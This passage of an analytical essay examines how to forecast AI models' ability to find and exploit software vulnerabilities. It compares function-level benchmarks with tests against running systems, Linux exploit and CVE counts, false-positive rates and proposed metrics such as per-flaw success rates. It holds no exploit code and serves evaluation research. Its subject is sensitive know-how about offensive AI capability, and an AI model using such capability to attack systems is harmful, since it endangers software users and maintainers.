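The later result of 166 exploits suggests that the mid-year tests may not have shown everything GPT-5.6 Sol could do. The assessment may still have been correct, because taking control of a machine from an ordinary account is less than a complete attack. But the result suggests that a model's apparent ability depends heavily on the software around it, which improves after the assessment ends.

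Irregular's reports contain another kind of forecast. The company estimates the difficulty of each FrontierCyber challenge before a model attempts it and adjusts the estimate afterwards, according to *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. The results in the table don't follow those estimates closely. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard ones than on medium ones. Chance could explain this if the groups are small, but only the elite challenges clearly matched their difficulty label.

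The same report judged that GPT-5.6 Sol had not crossed a new threshold, because GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe flaws that turned up. A forecast based on the small step between those two models would have missed the jump to GPT-6 Astra.

*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that US agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models. Outsiders won't be able to check forecasts that rest on classified results. Constantin also cites David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, whose agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks.

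Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reports that Torvalds, who leads Linux development, thinks the worst of the flood of AI-prompted patches may be over. He based this on the size of recent kernel updates, but a few weeks is too short a period to tell whether he is right. A stronger model could start another wave, given the difference between 166 and 948 exploits.

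These judgements rely on tests against running systems or on counts of patches, not on function-level scores, and several were still outdated within months. Better indicators reduce the error, but the next model's ability remains hard to predict.

### Why the outcome itself gave no warning

Forecasts that extrapolate the number of flaws people actually fix, rather than test results, can miss sudden jumps. TechSpot (2026) reports that Linux kernel releases 6.9 through 6.19 fixed an average of around 500 CVEs each, and that the number then climbed to nearly 2,000 per release. The flat trend across those eleven releases would have supported a confident but wrong prediction of about 500 for the next one.

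Such counts also depend on more than the models' ability. They rise when more people scan the code, and they lag behind discovery because someone has to confirm each flaw and write a fix. OpenAI argues that the bottleneck has moved from finding vulnerabilities to patching them. Forecasters therefore have to specify whether they are predicting the number of flaws that models report, that someone has confirmed, or that maintainers have fixed. These numbers can differ widely, as Anthropic's 29,000 candidates and 6,000 reviewed reports show.

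### The case for keeping function-level tests

Many programs can't be run when someone wants to check them. A developer may have only a fragment of the code, the program may need unusual hardware, or the change under review may not compile yet. A detector then has to judge the code from its text, and a function-level test directly measures how well it does this.

A cheap detector can also filter the functions that an expensive agent examines. The trained probe by Lbath and Amini screens 1,000 functions for about $1. If it discarded half of the benign functions and kept most of the vulnerable ones, agents would have far less code to examine. In this role, its score on a function-level test directly measures its usefulness.

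Running the program to check for a flaw also has limits. It works well when the flaw causes a crash or a forbidden memory access, but a missing permission check may cause neither, because the program runs normally and gives the data to the wrong person. Someone has to decide what the program should have done, which again requires good judgement about code.

False alarms are another reason, because reports about discovery usually give the number of real flaws but seldom the number of false positives. Okta's *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models* (2026) describes a scan of hundreds of repositories with two models and four pipelines. The company accepted in advance that this would produce duplicates, more work for reviewers and possibly more false positives. A function-level test includes a known set of benign functions, so it gives a false positive rate that can be compared across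 models.

The findings that models produce can still need a lot of sorting. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports on an experiment by the security company Echo in which three models produced 446 findings on three open-source projects. After Echo removed repeats, false positives and harmless behaviour, 121 distinct issues remained. The models had rated 45% of the findings high or critical, but only 26% kept such a rating after validation.

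### The case against using them as a leading indicator

These uses concern how good a detector is today. The plain function-level score failed as a leading indicator because it didn't move before the outcome, or even in the same direction. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, it showed no clear rise while models went from finding isolated vulnerabilities to finding thousands.

Scores also depend heavily on things that have little to do with a model's ability. Rewritten instructions raised one model's pair-correct score by almost 26 points, about twice GPT-4's score in 2024. F1 varies with how often a model flags code as vulnerable. Wrong labels and missing context limit how high scores can go, and nobody knows the exact limit. A forecaster therefore can't easily tell whether flat scores mean that models have stopped improving or that the test can no longer measure their improvement.

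This criticism may apply only to the plain version of the test. When a judge scored the explanations in OpenVul, large models clearly beat small ones, and Claude Opus 5.5 with search tools reached a net score of 39.5 points on PrimeVul. A paired test with tools and scored explanations may well track discovery much better, but so far researchers have run such a test on only a few models from the same period. Comparing its slope with CyberGym's would require results for GPT-4, o3 and Opus 4.6 in the same set-up.

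### Measurements that would forecast better

The most useful addition would be the model's success rate on each of many flaws, measured over many runs. A benchmark that reports only whether a model solved a case can't distinguish a flaw the model finds once in 100 runs from one it never finds. Models will find the first kind routinely as soon as runs get cheaper, so the number of such flaws gives some warning of future discoveries.

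swelljoe (2026), in *Will It Mythos?*, has built a small test that could serve as a starting point. It consists of nine flaws that Mythos had found. Each model gets the source code from before the fix and the name of the file to examine, with no hint about the flaw. Several models can recognise each flaw when someone points them to it and tells them what to look for. When they have to search, finding four of the nine is a leading score. The difficulty is therefore mostly in the search, which a function-level test leaves out by choosing the function in advance.

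However, one run per flaw leaves the result very uncertain. A model that finds four of the nine flaws could have a true success rate from about 14% to 79%. One small open model found four only because technical failures gave it extra attempts. The models also had network access and could have looked up the published reports, although swelljoe saw no sign that they did.

A good series would use flaws that became public after the models' training ended. Carlini and colleagues moved from known to unknown flaws partly because a model may remember a known one. Counts of new flaws are hard to compare across generations, because flaws are removed from the code as they are fixed, leaving the next model with the flaws that are harder to find. Running all generations on the same frozen copy of a program would avoid this.

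The software around the model should stay the same too. On ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit a given flaw, The Decoder gives OpenAI's score for GPT-5.5-Cyber as 39.5%, while Bot Mutiny gives 32.1% for the later GPT-5.6 Cyber and 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber. The drop from GPT-5.5-Cyber to GPT-5.6 Cyber is more likely due to a change in test conditions between announcements than to a much weaker model. The comparison of 166 and 948 Linux exploits is more informative because both models ran in the same pipeline.

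Cost per confirmed flaw would combine several of these factors. It falls when a model succeeds more often, when a run becomes cheaper, and when the check rejects false reports more efficiently. OpenAI's figure of about $1,280 is one data point. It covers model use but not reviewers' time, which may soon be the larger part of the cost. We would learn more about the trend from a second figure, for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same pipeline, than from the whole series of plain function-level scores.

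Forecasters also need to know how many flaws remain to be found, which they can estimate from the overlap between models. Of Echo's 121 issues, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two and one by all three. Ecologists use similar counts to estimate how many species they have missed. With three samples, a standard formula adds (2/3) × 100² / (2 × 20), or about 167, to the 121 known issues, for a total near 290. This estimate is rough because the three models may specialise in different kinds of flaws, and many of the issues were minor. But it suggests that these projects contained more issues than the three models found together.

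Tests of this kind were already possible in 2024. In *Benchmarking OpenAI o1 in Cyber Security* (2024), models wrote inputs for a program, studied why earlier attempts had failed and tried again. An attempt counted only if the input made the program produce the expected error report. Repeating this test with every new model would have been a better way to forecast real vulnerability discovery at the time than extrapolating from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 results on PrimeVul.
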